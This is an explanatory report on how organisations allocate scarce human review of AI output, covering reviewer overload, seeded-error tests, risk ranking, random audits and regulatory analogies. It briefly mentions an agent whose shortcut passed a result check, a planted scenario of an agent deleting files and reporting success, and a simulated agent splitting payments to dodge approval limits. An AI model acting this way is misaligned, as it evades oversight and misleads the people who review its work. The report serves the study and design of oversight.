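Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it enters the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. They had doubled it by April 2026, ten months later. The company had also grown, so the total number of pull requests had risen 3.1-fold since early 2025. The number of reviewers had risen only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

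The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The table applies these percentages to the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person reviewed it without commenting | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
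| **Total** | **100** | **310** |

Reviewers as a group commented on more pull requests than before, so they had not stopped doing careful work. But the typical reviewer still commented on only about three a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. People seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for close reading, and most of the additional work received a quick approval or no human review. AI reviewers filled much of the gap, and the share of pull requests they checked rose from about 19% to 84%.

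It is unclear whether the thinner review did any damage. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. In the two weeks after an AI-written change entered the product, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature to the same code repository. Some of the comments that disappeared may have been trivial. However, He and colleagues caution that these measures miss undiscovered defects and rule out only a sudden drop in quality. The company was also unusually enthusiastic about AI and did not limit its use.

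*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line. Code from automated accounts received far fewer still. A few firms have deliberately abandoned human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes StrongDM's instructions to its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

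The heaviest users can no longer read everything their agents produce. In October 2026, Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long Anthropic's employees would need to read a week of their agents' output. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the results by department.

| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
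| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

The estimate assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute, which is reasonable for prose but probably too fast for checking code. But much of the output is intermediate work that nobody would need to read in full. An engineer who spent every working hour reading would still have to skip more than 90% of the output.

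Reviewers are also under pressure to answer quickly. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, reports that waiting for people takes up 80% of the elapsed time in Anthropic's agent sessions. One engineer compared the agents to children who sound as alarmed when they want a juice box opened as a child with a bleeding finger would. When every request sounds equally urgent, the reviewer has to work out which one matters before reviewing it.

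### What people do when they oversee agents

Passi and Singh describe three kinds of oversight work: auditing an agent's work after it finishes, monitoring the agent while it runs, and steering it beforehand through instructions and limits. They observed a computational biology lab that tests how well agents handle ordinary research tasks.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It used a single fly to represent the whole group instead of calculating an average for each fly and combining the averages. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The team discovered the shortcut only by auditing how the agent had reached its answer. Someone who checked only the result would have approved a method that could fail badly on the next group of flies.

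Audits like this take time. In another study that Passi and Singh cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log was 7,230 words long. Reading it at 250 words a minute would take about half an hour, far longer than looking up the answer.

Monitoring adds a time limit, so the laboratory's lead researcher looked for a few revealing signs instead of reading everything. When an agent analysed how flies walk, he plotted the positions of the left and right front legs, which should alternate. If they didn't, something had already gone wrong. But an agent could shift every label by one video frame when moving data between a programming language that counts from zero and another that counts from one, and the plot could still look plausible.

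Steering can prevent some of these errors, but it shifts work to whoever writes the instructions. The team debated whether to give agents only a goal or to spell out the method. Detailed instructions leave less room for a bad shortcut, but someone has to foresee the shortcut. A user who has to specify every step may save little time by using an agent.

### Seeded-error tests

A company could measure how much its reviewers miss by planting known faults in the cases they review. Airports do this with a system called threat image projection. While a screener examines X-rays of real luggage, software occasionally adds an image of a weapon to a bag, then shows a message that the screener has caught or missed a fake weapon. An airport can estimate a screener's miss rate within months this way, whereas real bombs are so rare that it could wait decades for enough of them.

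The false images also give screeners immediate feedback and make weapons appear slightly more often, much like the practice sessions that Wolfe and colleagues tried. The benefit may be smaller in an airport because the images are still uncommon.

For people who review AI systems, the equivalent would be a transcript with a known fault, such as an agent that deletes another team's files and reports success. The company could insert it before the automated monitor to test the whole chain, or directly into the review queue to test only the people. Apollo Research planted failures at OpenAI and Anthropic to measure what monitoring tools miss. Bodkin and colleagues observe that a similar proposal, called oversight red-teaming, also emphasises automated systems over what the people involved understand.

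Planted faults could also show which of the three effects is doing the damage.

| Effect | Compare the share of planted faults that reviewers find |
|---|---|
| Declining vigilance | Early in a shift and late in a shift |
| Rarity | In queues with many real or planted faults and in queues with few |
| Automation bias | With the monitor's verdict visible and with it hidden |

Suppose a team reviews 50 transcripts a week, as Anthropic's does, and the company adds an average of two and a half with planted faults, or 130 a year. If reviewers found 91 of them, or 70%, the true rate would probably be between 62% and 78%, which is precise enough to be useful. Comparing conditions takes more data. To tell reliably whether hiding the monitor's verdict had raised detection from 70% to 85%, the company would need about 120 planted faults under each condition, which would take nearly two years in total.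 A separate exercise with many planted faults would give an answer sooner, but faults would no longer be rare for the reviewers.

Planted cases may overstate how well reviewers catch real faults. Reviewers may learn to recognise them, for example because the file names look invented, and a fault that a tester can think of may be easier to notice than one that nobody expected. The company should also count how often reviewers report a fault in clean transcripts, since a reviewer who flags everything will find every planted fault.

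People also behave differently when they suspect a test. Srigley and colleagues (2014) used electronic sensors to count how often hospital staff cleaned their hands, and found the rate was about three times as high when staff could see an auditor. A reviewer who suspects that this week's queue contains planted faults will probably read more carefully than usual, and the company will then overestimate how much its reviewers normally catch. The company can reduce this problem by planting faults all year at unpredictable times. Reviewers would know that any transcript might be a test, and if that made them more careful, they would be more careful with real cases too.

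### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

There is good reason to limit how long people do monotonous work. EU rules say that airport screeners should not normally examine a continuous flow of X-ray images for more than 20 minutes without a break of at least ten minutes from the screen. The mammography trial gives less reason to expect such a short limit to help people who read varied transcripts. A limit on the number of cases may matter more, because the software company's reviewers responded to a doubled load mainly with silent approvals. But cases above the limit would then be reviewed by software or not at all. He et al. recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may skip human review, which is better than having overworked reviewers approve changes unread.

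Rotation helps with tiredness too. Mackworth's volunteers kept up their performance when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. But rotation doesn't make problems any less rare, because the next reviewer faces the same queue. It may also take more time in AI review than at an airport, since a new reviewer has to work out the purpose of a long-running agent's actions.

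Asking reviewers for their own judgment before they see the AI system's answer can reduce automation bias. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two similar methods, such as making people wait for the answer, in an experiment with 199 participants. Together, the methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explaining the suggestions did, though participants liked them less. But people can become too attached to their first answer. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found that veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional judgment were less likely to agree with an AI system afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. Asking for a judgment first therefore suits cases where accepting a wrong suggestion is much worse than rejecting a good one. Reviewers must also read each case in full, so the method would not suit a developer who answers hundreds of permission requests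 a day.

Accountability may also help. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors question staff about work they have accepted from AI agents, without letting them consult an AI system. If none of the people responsible could explain the work, development that depended on it would stop until someone could. Nobody has yet shown that such audits prevent harm, and staff could end up just rehearsing answers.

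Showing people fewer but better-chosen cases is probably the most promising remedy, because it leaves more time for each case and makes problems less rare. The radiologists missed 12% of cancers instead of 30% when the same images appeared in a mix where cancer was more common. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests reserving the strongest warnings for actions that are hard to undo, so that a request to delete a database looks different from a request to list its contents.

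*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated approval systems, assuming that each request makes people more likely to approve the next. Asking less often helped only if the remaining requests were the ones that mattered. In one simulated attack, an agent split a large payment into amounts small enough to need no approval, so no reviewer saw them. The attack succeeded every time until the simulation included a limit on the total.

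## How can scarce reviewer time be divided by risk?

Reviewers catch a larger share of problems when they have fewer, better-chosen cases, but someone has to choose those cases. A reasonable aim is to spend the next hour of review where it would prevent the most expected harm. That isn't always where the risk is highest, because a review achieves little if the reviewer is unlikely to recognise the fault or if the harm has already happened.

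### The value of one more review

The expected benefit of reviewing a case can be written as:

harm averted per hour = probability of a fault × harm if nobody acts × chance that the reviewer catches it × share of the harm that can still be stopped ÷ hours needed

"Harm if nobody acts" combines severity with exposure. All the figures below are invented.

| Case | Probability of a fault | Harm if nobody acts | Chance of catching it | Share still stoppable | Hours | Harm averted per hour |
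|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent run that ended yesterday | 20% | 1,000 | 80% | 5% | 1 | 8 |
| Agent run still under way | 5% | 1,000 | 80% | 90% | 1 | 36 |
| Dosing tool in a few clinics | 2% | 5,000 | 50% | 100% | 5 | 10 |

The finished run has the highest risk (20% × 1,000 = 200, compared with 50 and 100 for the others), but reviewing it prevents the least harm per hour because most of the damage has already happened. The dosing tool would rank first if a pharmacist could check it in one hour instead of five.

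Meta ranks posts for review by severity, virality and likelihood of a violation, which covers part of this formula. Virality is a rough guide to how much harm is still to come, since a post that is spreading quickly will have many more readers tomorrow. The published criteria don't include how long a review takes or how likely the reviewer is to get it right. Meta says its reviewers used to spend most of their time on posts users had reported, which often meant too much time on minor or clearly harmless ones.

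In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a review queue should account for how easily a reviewer could correct an error. They assembled 720 answers to questions about financial documents and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong, and assumed there was time to review 144. They ranked the answers in one queue by how likely they were to be wrong. For the other queue, they also factored in the severity of the error and whether the available evidence pointed to a clear correction.

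Nearly all the answers at the top of both queues were wrong, so the two were equally good at finding errors. But only about 43 of the errors in the first queue could be corrected from the evidence, compared with about 102 in the second. The second queue's serious drawback was that it left more of the severe errors unreviewed. In a breakdown by type, it missed every answer that overstated the scope of a finding, because those were hard to correct.

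This test involved no people. Fixed rules decided which errors were correctable, and queues got no credit for answers that a reviewer could have withheld. In practice, a hospital can block a doubtful dosing recommendation without knowing the right dose. The share of harm that can still be stopped should therefore include harm that a reviewer could prevent by blocking or withdrawing an output. Otherwise, severe errors will rank too low.

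### Dividing reviews between products

A manager also has to divide reviewers among whole products. The first reviews of a product usually catch more than later ones, because reviewers tend to find the most common and obvious faults first. A simple way to model this is:

harm caught = H(1 − e^(−n/k))

Here *H* is the total harm that reviewers could catch, *n* is the number of reviews, and *k* is the number of reviews needed to catch about 63% of the harm. The formula assumes that each review removes a fraction 1/*k* of the remaining harm, so the next review catches (H/k)e^(−n/k).

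Suppose a company can afford 1,000 reviews. Its flagship product has H = 100 and k = 500, and its long tail of small products has H = 60 and k = 300. If the company gives the flagship 950 reviews, the next flagship review would catch about 0.03 units of harm and the next long-tail review about 0.17. Moving one review to the long tail would gain about 0.14 units. The company should keep moving reviews until the next one would catch the same amount in either place:

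(100/500)e^(−n₁/500) = (60/300)e^(−n₂/300)

Both fractions equal 0.2, so n₁/500 must equal n₂/300. With 1,000 reviews in total, that gives 625 for the flagship and 375 for the long tail.

| Flagship / long tail | Caught in flagship | Caught in long tail | Total caught | Next flagship review | Next long-tail review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950 / 50 | 85 | 9 | 94 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 625 / 375 | 71 | 43 | 114 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
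| 500 / 500 | 63 | 49 | 112 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The flagship still gets most of the reviews, but the company catches about a fifth more harm than with the 950/50 split. If long-tail reviews took longer, the company would compare harm caught per hour instead of per review.

The estimates don't have to be very accurate, since even an even split catches almost as much as the best one. If the long tail contained only 30 units of harm instead of 60, the 625/375 split would catch about 93 units, still slightly more than the 90 from the 950/50 split. The 950/50 split would be best only if the long tail contained about 11 units.

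Managers who look at average results could easily underestimate the gain from moving reviewers to the long tail. With the 950/50 split, reviewers catch an average of 0.18 units per long-tail review, twice the 0.09 they catch per flagship review. But one more long-tail review would catch almost six times as much as one more flagship review.

The rule assumes that returns fall steadily. A reviewer who has never seen a clinic's dosing tool may learn nothing useful in the first hour and find a serious fault in the fifth. In that case, 50 reviews spread over 50 unfamiliar products might catch fewer faults than 50 reviews of one product, and the company should assign reviewers in larger blocks.

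When software ranks cases well, the benefit of reviewing more of them can fall very quickly. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) tested a method that ranks hiring decisions by signs of bias. Reviewers would find half of the harmed candidates by checking the top 1% of decisions, but only 55% by checking the top 5%. Random review would find 6% for the same effort. The other 45% of harmed candidates would be in the rest of the queue, which the paper describes as unaffected decisions that need no review. To find them, the employer would need a different ranking method or a random sample.

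### Finding harm and measuring it

To divide reviews this way, a company needs an estimate of *H* for each product. Reviews aimed at the most suspicious cases catch the most harm, but they give a poor estimate of total harm. *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) points out that a platform may remove more hate speech because users post more of it, because moderators work harder, or because the rules have changed.

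Facebook (2021) said its most important measure was prevalence, or how much of what people see breaks the rules, because it includes violations the company's systems missed.

Reviewers can measure prevalence more efficiently if they don't sample every group at the same rate. In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman showed how to choose the sample sizes that give the most precise overall estimate. Under Neyman allocation, each group's share of the sample is proportional to its size multiplied by its variability:

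share of sample = N × S ÷ (sum of N × S over all groups)

*N* is the number of cases in the group and *S* is the standard deviation, which measures how much the cases differ. If a fraction *p* of the cases are faulty and the rest are fine, *S* is √(p(1 − p)). When almost every case in a group is fine, the cases vary little, so a smaller sample is enough. In this invented example, one group is much larger and the other has many more faults per case.

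| | Large group | Small group |
|---|---|---|
| Cases (*N*) | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Fault rate (*p*) | 0.1% | 2% |
| Standard deviation (*S*) | 0.032 | 0.14 |
| *N* × *S* | about 28,400 | 14,000 |
| Share of cases | 90% | 10% |
| Share of sample | 67% | 33% |

With 3,000 reviews, the company would sample about 2,010 cases from the large group and 990 from the small one. If it sampled in proportion to group size instead, it would need about 4,760 reviews to estimate the overall fault rate with the same precision.

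A team that only wanted to find faults would spend all its time on the small group. Reviewing 3,000 random cases there would uncover about 60 faults, compared with about 22 under Neyman allocation, but the team would learn nothing about the large group, which contains about 900 faults. If faults in one group were more severe, the company could multiply that group's *N* × *S* by the severity to estimate harm more precisely, rather than just the number of faults.

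One sample can partly serve both purposes. The company can sample suspicious cases more often, as long as every case has some chance of selection and the company knows that chance. If a suspicious case was ten times as likely to be chosen as an ordinary one, it counts for a tenth as much in the estimate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) uses machine learning to help select the sample and a language model to label it. People would still need to check some of the labels, because the estimate would miss any fault that the language model cannot recognise.

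### What can a clean sample rule out?

Suppose a reviewer examines 50 random conversations from a small product and finds no faults. If the true fault rate were *p*, the chance that all *n* cases in a sample were clean would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest fault rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives this formula for small medical trials in which nobody suffers a particular side effect. For 50 cases it gives 5.8%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases, a shortcut called the rule of three, gives nearly the same answer (3 ÷ 50 = 6%). After 50 clean conversations, the product could still be giving a faulty answer to about one user in 17.

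The limit applies only to the group that was sampled. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug-safety specialists also use the rule for subgroups, such as patients of a particular age. If a company reviewed 1,000 random conversations spread evenly over 24 languages and found no faults, the overall fault rate would probably be below 0.3%. But each language would have only about 42 conversations, so the rate in any one language could still be about 7%.

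The rule also holds only if reviewers recognise every fault they see. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial with no reported side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If a seeded-error test showed that reviewers catch 70% of faults, the limit after 50 cases with no faults found would rise from 6% to about 8.6% (6% ÷ 0.7).

In a very large system, even a low upper limit on the fault rate can leave room for many faults. Anthropic's reviewers read about 50 internal transcripts a week. If five of those were chosen at random from all traffic, that would give 260 random reviews a year. Finding no faults in them would put the fault rate below about 1.2%. With at least 50 million transcripts a week, that could still mean more than half a million faulty ones each week. The sample would help rule out a very common problem but reveal little about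 a rare one.

### Why some reviews should be random

A company that reviews only where it expects harm may never discover that its expectations are wrong. If it believed that the long tail in the earlier example contained 11 units of harm, it would choose the 950/50 split. It would then have only 50 long-tail reviews in which to discover that the true figure was 60, and with a lower initial estimate it might have none. A random-audit floor prevents this by reserving some reviews for randomly chosen cases, including ones that no monitor or user has flagged.

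The floor makes a fairly small difference to how much harm the company catches. If it set aside 100 of its 1,000 reviews for random checks and divided the other 900 in the best way, it would catch about 108 units of harm instead of 114, even if the random checks caught nothing. By comparison, if a wrong estimate led it to choose the 950/50 split, it would catch about 20 fewer units.

Random audits also reveal faults that a monitor consistently overlooks. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used eight configurations of GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister by policy topic. For 191 questions, all eight agreed on a topic that differed from the one human coders had chosen. A system that asked people to check only the questions on which the configurations disagreed would have skipped all 191. The coders may have been wrong about some of them, but a person would have to check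 to find out.

By the rule of three, reviewers must examine about 300 random cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fault when 1% of cases are faulty. Reviewing 300 cases for each of 500 small products would take 150,000 reviews. The company could instead sort the products into ten groups of similar ones and sample 300 cases from each group, or 3,000 in total. At 100 random audits a month, that would still take two and a half years. If the company only needed to detect a fault rate of 2.5% in each group, it could sample about 120 cases per group and finish in one year.

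Grouping products for review can hide a bad one. If one of 50 equally busy products gave faulty answers 40% of the time and the others were perfect, the group's fault rate would be only 0.8%. A sample of 300 answers would have about a 9% chance of containing no faults. Even if it contained two or three, reviewers would have to notice that they all came from the same product.

Random audits are impractical for detecting extremely rare disasters. Showing that a failure occurs in fewer than one case in a million would take about three million reviews that find no failures. For such failures, a company has to depend more on testing before release and on controls that block dangerous actions.

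### Can a company learn where people are needed as it goes?

Neyman allocation requires the company to know how variable each group is before it has reviewed many cases, so one solution is to run a small pilot first. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes an audit of AI-labelled LinkedIn records. In a pilot of 350 records, misses accounted for about 91% of the estimated bias in the results, so the method assigned the next round of checks to records the model had not flagged. After the researchers added a rule about location to the labelling, misses accounted for only about half of the bias, and the method divided the next round between flagged and unflagged records.

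However, small pilots can mislead. In a simulated check where misses caused 12% of the bias, a pilot of 400 records gave an estimate of 45% for their share, with a plausible range from 12% to 80%. A pilot of 1,500 records gave 21%.

Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, avoid a separate pilot by updating the allocation after every human check. In their setting, an AI model gives a cheap prediction for every case in many different tasks, and people supply correct answers for some cases in each task. The aim is to estimate the average answer for every task as accurately as possible. The best number of human answers for a task is proportional to:

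√(w × A ÷ c)

Here *w* is the task's importance, *c* is the cost of a human answer, and *A* is the variation in people's answers that the AI predictions don't explain. Because of the square root, a task with four times as much unexplained variation gets only twice as many human answers. The equal-returns rule applies here too, because at the optimum another dollar spent on any task would reduce the total weighted error by the same amount.

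Since *A* is unknown at first, the method starts with three human answers per task. It then repeatedly picks the task where another answer seems most valuable for its cost, with a bonus for tasks whose *A* is still uncertain. In simulations with 100 tasks, the method needed 18–23% fewer human answers than an even split to reach the same accuracy.

The savings were much smaller on real data, which consisted of more than 2,000 people's answers to 68 survey questions and a language model's predictions of those answers. With at least 2,000 human answers in total, the method needed 2.5–4.5% fewer answers than an even split. With fewer than about 1,650, or 24 per question, the even split was more accurate. On yes-or-no questions, the first few people sometimes agreed by chance, so the method underestimated the variation and collected too few further answers.

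That weakness could be much worse in AI oversight, where faults are rare. If 2% of a product's outputs were faulty, the first three a reviewer checked would all be clean 94% of the time, and the product would appear to have no variation. The method never abandons a product completely because of the bonus for uncertainty, but a company should probably start with far more than three reviews per product. The modest savings on the survey also suggest that an even split is a good default until the company has evidence of large differences. When the researchers made the questions differ greatly in importance, cost and difficulty at once, their method's error was up to 40% lower than that of an even split.

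Reviewers' time can also be divided within a single case. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) studied 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They divided the review of a paper into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and ethics. A language model scored every aspect, and the researchers asked which ones a person should also judge to predict the average score its reviewers gave the paper.

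Their rule favours an aspect if people's judgments of it vary in ways the AI scores don't predict, and if that unexplained variation helps to predict the paper's overall score. A large error by the AI model is not enough by itself, because if the model always rated clarity one point too high, software could subtract the point without involving a person. The predictions were clearly worse when the researchers instead chose two aspects by how much they expected the AI model and people to disagree.

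With GPT-5-mini's scores alone, the predictions were off by about 0.70 points on a ten-point scale. Adding human judgments of three aspects reduced the error to 0.475, about the same as using human judgments of all ten without the AI scores (0.481). Results with two other AI models were similar. The rule always chose the same three aspects: whether the evidence supported the claims, originality and significance. A fixed list of those three would have worked just as well, so an organisation may need this kind of analysis only occasionally, to decide what goes on the list.

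The rule never chose ethics as a topic for human judgment because only 1.6–3.8% of the reviews discussed it, so the human judgments of ethics hardly varied and could explain little of the difference between papers' scores. A rare but serious ethical problem would therefore go unexamined. Tan and colleagues recommend that organisations require a person to judge such topics in every case. Requiring this for ethics added one judgment per paper and made almost no difference to the accuracy of the predictions. They also recommend full human reviews of a random sample of cases.

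These results are probably optimistic, as the researchers acknowledge. A language model extracted the "human judgments" from past reviews, so no reviewers took part in the experiment, and the judgments came from the same people whose scores the method was meant to predict. When the researchers predicted other reviewers' scores instead, three aspects still provided about 89–95% of the benefit of adding all ten human judgments to the AI scores. But matching past scores doesn't mean the decisions were good, and the time saved may be small because a reviewer has to read the paper before judging even one aspect.

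### How do simple risk tiers compare?

Many organisations don't have the data for any of these calculations, but they can instead sort AI systems into a few risk tiers and set a level of oversight for each. The US government's "high-impact" class is a simple example with two tiers. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) proposes a more detailed version based on how much the AI output influences a decision and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision could be.

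| Risk tier | Ratings for influence and consequence |
|---|---|
| High | Both are high |
| Medium-high | One is high and the other medium |
| Medium | Both are medium, or one is high and the other low |
| Low-medium | One is medium and the other low |
| Low | Both are low |

For the highest risks, a person makes the decision and the AI system only advises. In the middle tiers, a person must approve the system's output before it takes effect. In the lower tiers, the system acts by itself while people supervise and step in if something looks wrong. In the paper's examples, a bank's loan model is high-risk, a school's predictions of which students will struggle are medium-high, and a clinic's appointment scheduler is low to medium.

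Risk tiers are easy to explain and to check. An auditor can see whether a loan model is in the top tier without knowing its error rate. Tiers can also direct review to rare but severe harms that a rule based on past variation could miss. An obscure system can enter the top tier before anyone complains about it.

But tiers are too coarse to divide a fixed number of hours. A loan model that makes 200 decisions a year and one that makes two million could both be in the top tier, because the framework assigns tiers without counting the people each system affects. It also leaves out staffing, so if the top tier needed 3,000 hours of review and the organisation had 1,000, the tiers wouldn't show which 2,000 hours to cut.

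Assigning decisions to risk tiers also takes judgment. Kandikatla and Radeljić write in one passage that credit decisions typically need a person's approval, but in their loan example a loan officer has to make the decision. They illustrate the framework with hypothetical cases and don't test whether it reduces harm. Tiers are probably most useful for setting minimum requirements, with the remaining reviewer time going where it is expected to avert the most harm per hour.

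### A combined procedure

A company or public agency could combine these methods in five steps. The numbers are for a team that can do 1,000 reviews a month.

1. **Make an inventory.** The team lists every AI system in use, how many people or decisions it affects, what its outputs can change and whether anyone keeps records. If a system has no records, the first task is to start keeping them.
2. **Assign tiers.** Systems that could cause severe harm get a minimum number of reviews, say 150 a month between them, and a person's approval before any action that would be hard to undo. The team also decides which topics, such as child safety, a person must always check.
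3. **Rank the remaining cases.** The team estimates the harm averted per hour for flagged cases and works down the list. This might take 750 reviews.
4. **Reserve a random-audit floor.** The other 100 reviews go to cases chosen by chance from all systems, with extra sampling where fault rates vary most. Reviewers should not be told which cases are random, since they might read those less carefully.
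5. **Revise the allocation.** The team updates its estimates and moves reviewers towards the systems where the most recent reviews averted the most harm per hour.

The order in which reviewers take cases can matter a great deal, even if the number of reviewers stays the same. Arslan (2026), in *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias*, simulated a hospital where AI agents allocated beds and other AI agents audited the decisions. Overloaded auditors reviewed 65.6% of the biased decisions when they took cases in order of arrival, and 91.7% when they started with refusals and with decisions whose stated reasons mentioned a protected characteristic, such as religion.

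The share of biased decisions that the auditors caught also rose, from 56% to 79%, but the simulation included too few biased cases to rule out chance. Human auditors might behave differently, and the ranking would be less useful against bias that did not show in the stated reasons.

For the third step, working down a ranked list is safer than reviewing everything below a fixed confidence score. When Yorke flagged every answer with a score under 0.99, the share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0% across set-ups that were about equally accurate. In some set-ups, the score may have come from a point before the model gave its final answer. If a team relied on the threshold, a prompt change could nearly empty its review queue, and the team might conclude that the system had improved. A ranked list would still give reviewers cases to check, but the team would need to confirm that cases near the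 top contained more faults than random ones.

In the fifth step, the team should compare the lowest-ranked cases it reviewed for each system to see what moving a few reviews between systems would gain or lose. If the last 100 flagship reviews averted 3 units of harm and the last 100 long-tail reviews averted 17, some reviewers should move to the long tail. The random audits help here too, because a queue updated only with results from the cases it selected can reinforce its own mistakes.

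Revising the allocation too often would mean reacting to random variation. If 2% of a system's cases are faulty, 100 random reviews could easily turn up anything from no faults to five. The team might therefore combine three months of results before moving many reviewers. It might act sooner when a developer releases a new model or a deployer gives a system new powers, since the old fault rates may no longer apply.

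## Does targeting by risk work, and how can it fail?

Workplace inspectors and tax authorities allocated their limited hours by risk long before anyone had to review AI systems. Some also choose part of their cases at random, so researchers can measure what an inspection achieves.

### What a workplace inspection prevents

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the roughly 8 million workplaces they oversee. From 1999 to 2014, OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting programme covered hazardous industries. OSHA surveyed workplaces, mostly those with at least 40 employees, and put the ones with the highest injury rates on target lists. The rates were two years old by the time inspectors used them. Many local offices couldn't inspect every workplace on their list, so they entered the number they could manage and software picked that many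 at random.

Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, treated this lottery as an experiment. They compared serious injuries, meaning those that led to days off work, at workplaces the software had selected and those it had not. The sample contained 16,141 list entries from 2001 to 2010. Because selection was random, a later difference in injuries was probably due to the inspections.

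The workplaces picked for inspection had almost 4% fewer serious injuries over five years than the others. This difference understates the effect of an inspection, because inspectors failed to reach about 22% of the picked workplaces in that time and visited about 28% of the others. After adjusting for this, Johnson and colleagues estimate that an inspection prevented 9% of a workplace's serious injuries, or 2.4 injuries over five years. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes their estimate of the social benefit, about $125,000 per inspection, or some 35 times what an inspection cost OSHA.

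The 9% estimate is less certain than you might expect from a lottery. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the research, reports in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* that the researchers' pre-planned analysis found a reduction of only 3–4%. If inspections did nothing, chance would produce a result at least that strong about 7% of the time. *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (Peto, Hoesly and colleagues, 2016), an earlier study of the same programme, included a separate trial with 2,520 worksites and found no statistically significant effect. But that trial could rule out only reductions of more than 40%, so its result is compatible with a 9% reduction.

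### Predicted and preventable injuries

Johnson and colleagues then estimated what OSHA could have achieved by sending the same number of inspectors to different workplaces on its lists.

| Which workplaces inspectors visit | Injuries averted, compared with the actual programme |
|---|---|
| Highest injury rates two years earlier, then a lottery (actual programme) | 1 |
| Most injuries over the previous four years | 1.9 times |
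| Most predicted injuries | 2.1 times |
| Most injuries that an inspection is predicted to prevent | 2.2 times |

The last two rules need different predictions. To predict injuries, software learned from workplaces that had lost the lottery how many injuries to expect at a workplace of a given size, industry and history. To predict preventable injuries, it compared similar workplaces on both sides of the lottery:

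injuries averted = injuries without an inspection − injuries with one

Nobody can observe both numbers for the same workplace, so the second prediction depends on the lottery. Johnson and colleagues trained the software on half of the lottery sample, measured the results on the other half, and repeated this with 250 different splits.

Suppose a warehouse is expected to have 20 injuries, mostly back strains, and a factory 12, many of them from machines without guards. An inspection would prevent one injury at the warehouse and four at the factory. Under the third rule in the table, the inspector would visit the warehouse first, and under the fourth, the factory. In OSHA's case the two rules did almost equally well, presumably because workplaces with more injuries usually had more that an inspection could prevent. That may not hold for AI systems, where a hospital might find a serious fault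 in a model that only the developer can repair.

The simple four-year record achieved most of the gain without any machine learning. Conversable Economist points out that a workplace can top the list because of one bad year and then return to normal by itself. Using the number of injuries instead of the injury rate probably helped too. A workshop with 50 employees and 12 injuries per 100 has six injuries a year, while a plant with 1,000 employees and five per 100 has 50. An inspection that prevents 9% of injuries would prevent about 0.5 a year at the workshop and 4.5 at the plant. An AI company would make the same mistake if it ranked its products by complaints per user instead of total complaints.

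The doubling is simulated, since OSHA never used these rules. It doesn't seem to depend on hindsight, because software trained only on the 2001–2006 lists gave similar benefits on the 2007–2010 lists. But every rule in the table selected from workplaces that OSHA already knew had high injury rates. The results show that a regulator can target risk well or badly, but not how either approach compares with following complaints, or what inspectors would find at workplaces too small for the survey.

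### Why tax authorities audit people at random

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) targets most of its audits at returns that look wrong. It also picks about 15,000 returns a year at random from groups defined by income and tax credits, and examines them almost line by line. These random audits made up about 2% of all audits for tax year 2014. The IRS uses them to estimate how much tax people fail to pay, and to train software that selects returns for some of the targeted audits.

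Targeted audits alone would give a badly distorted estimate. Take 1,000 invented returns, of which 900 understate the tax due by an average of $100 and 100 by an average of $2,000. The true average is $290. If auditors examine nine of the first group (1%) and 50 of the second (50%), the average in the returns they examine will be about $1,710. They can correct this by dividing each amount by the return's chance of selection:

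(9 × $100 ÷ 0.01 + 50 × $2,000 ÷ 0.5) ÷ 1,000 = $290

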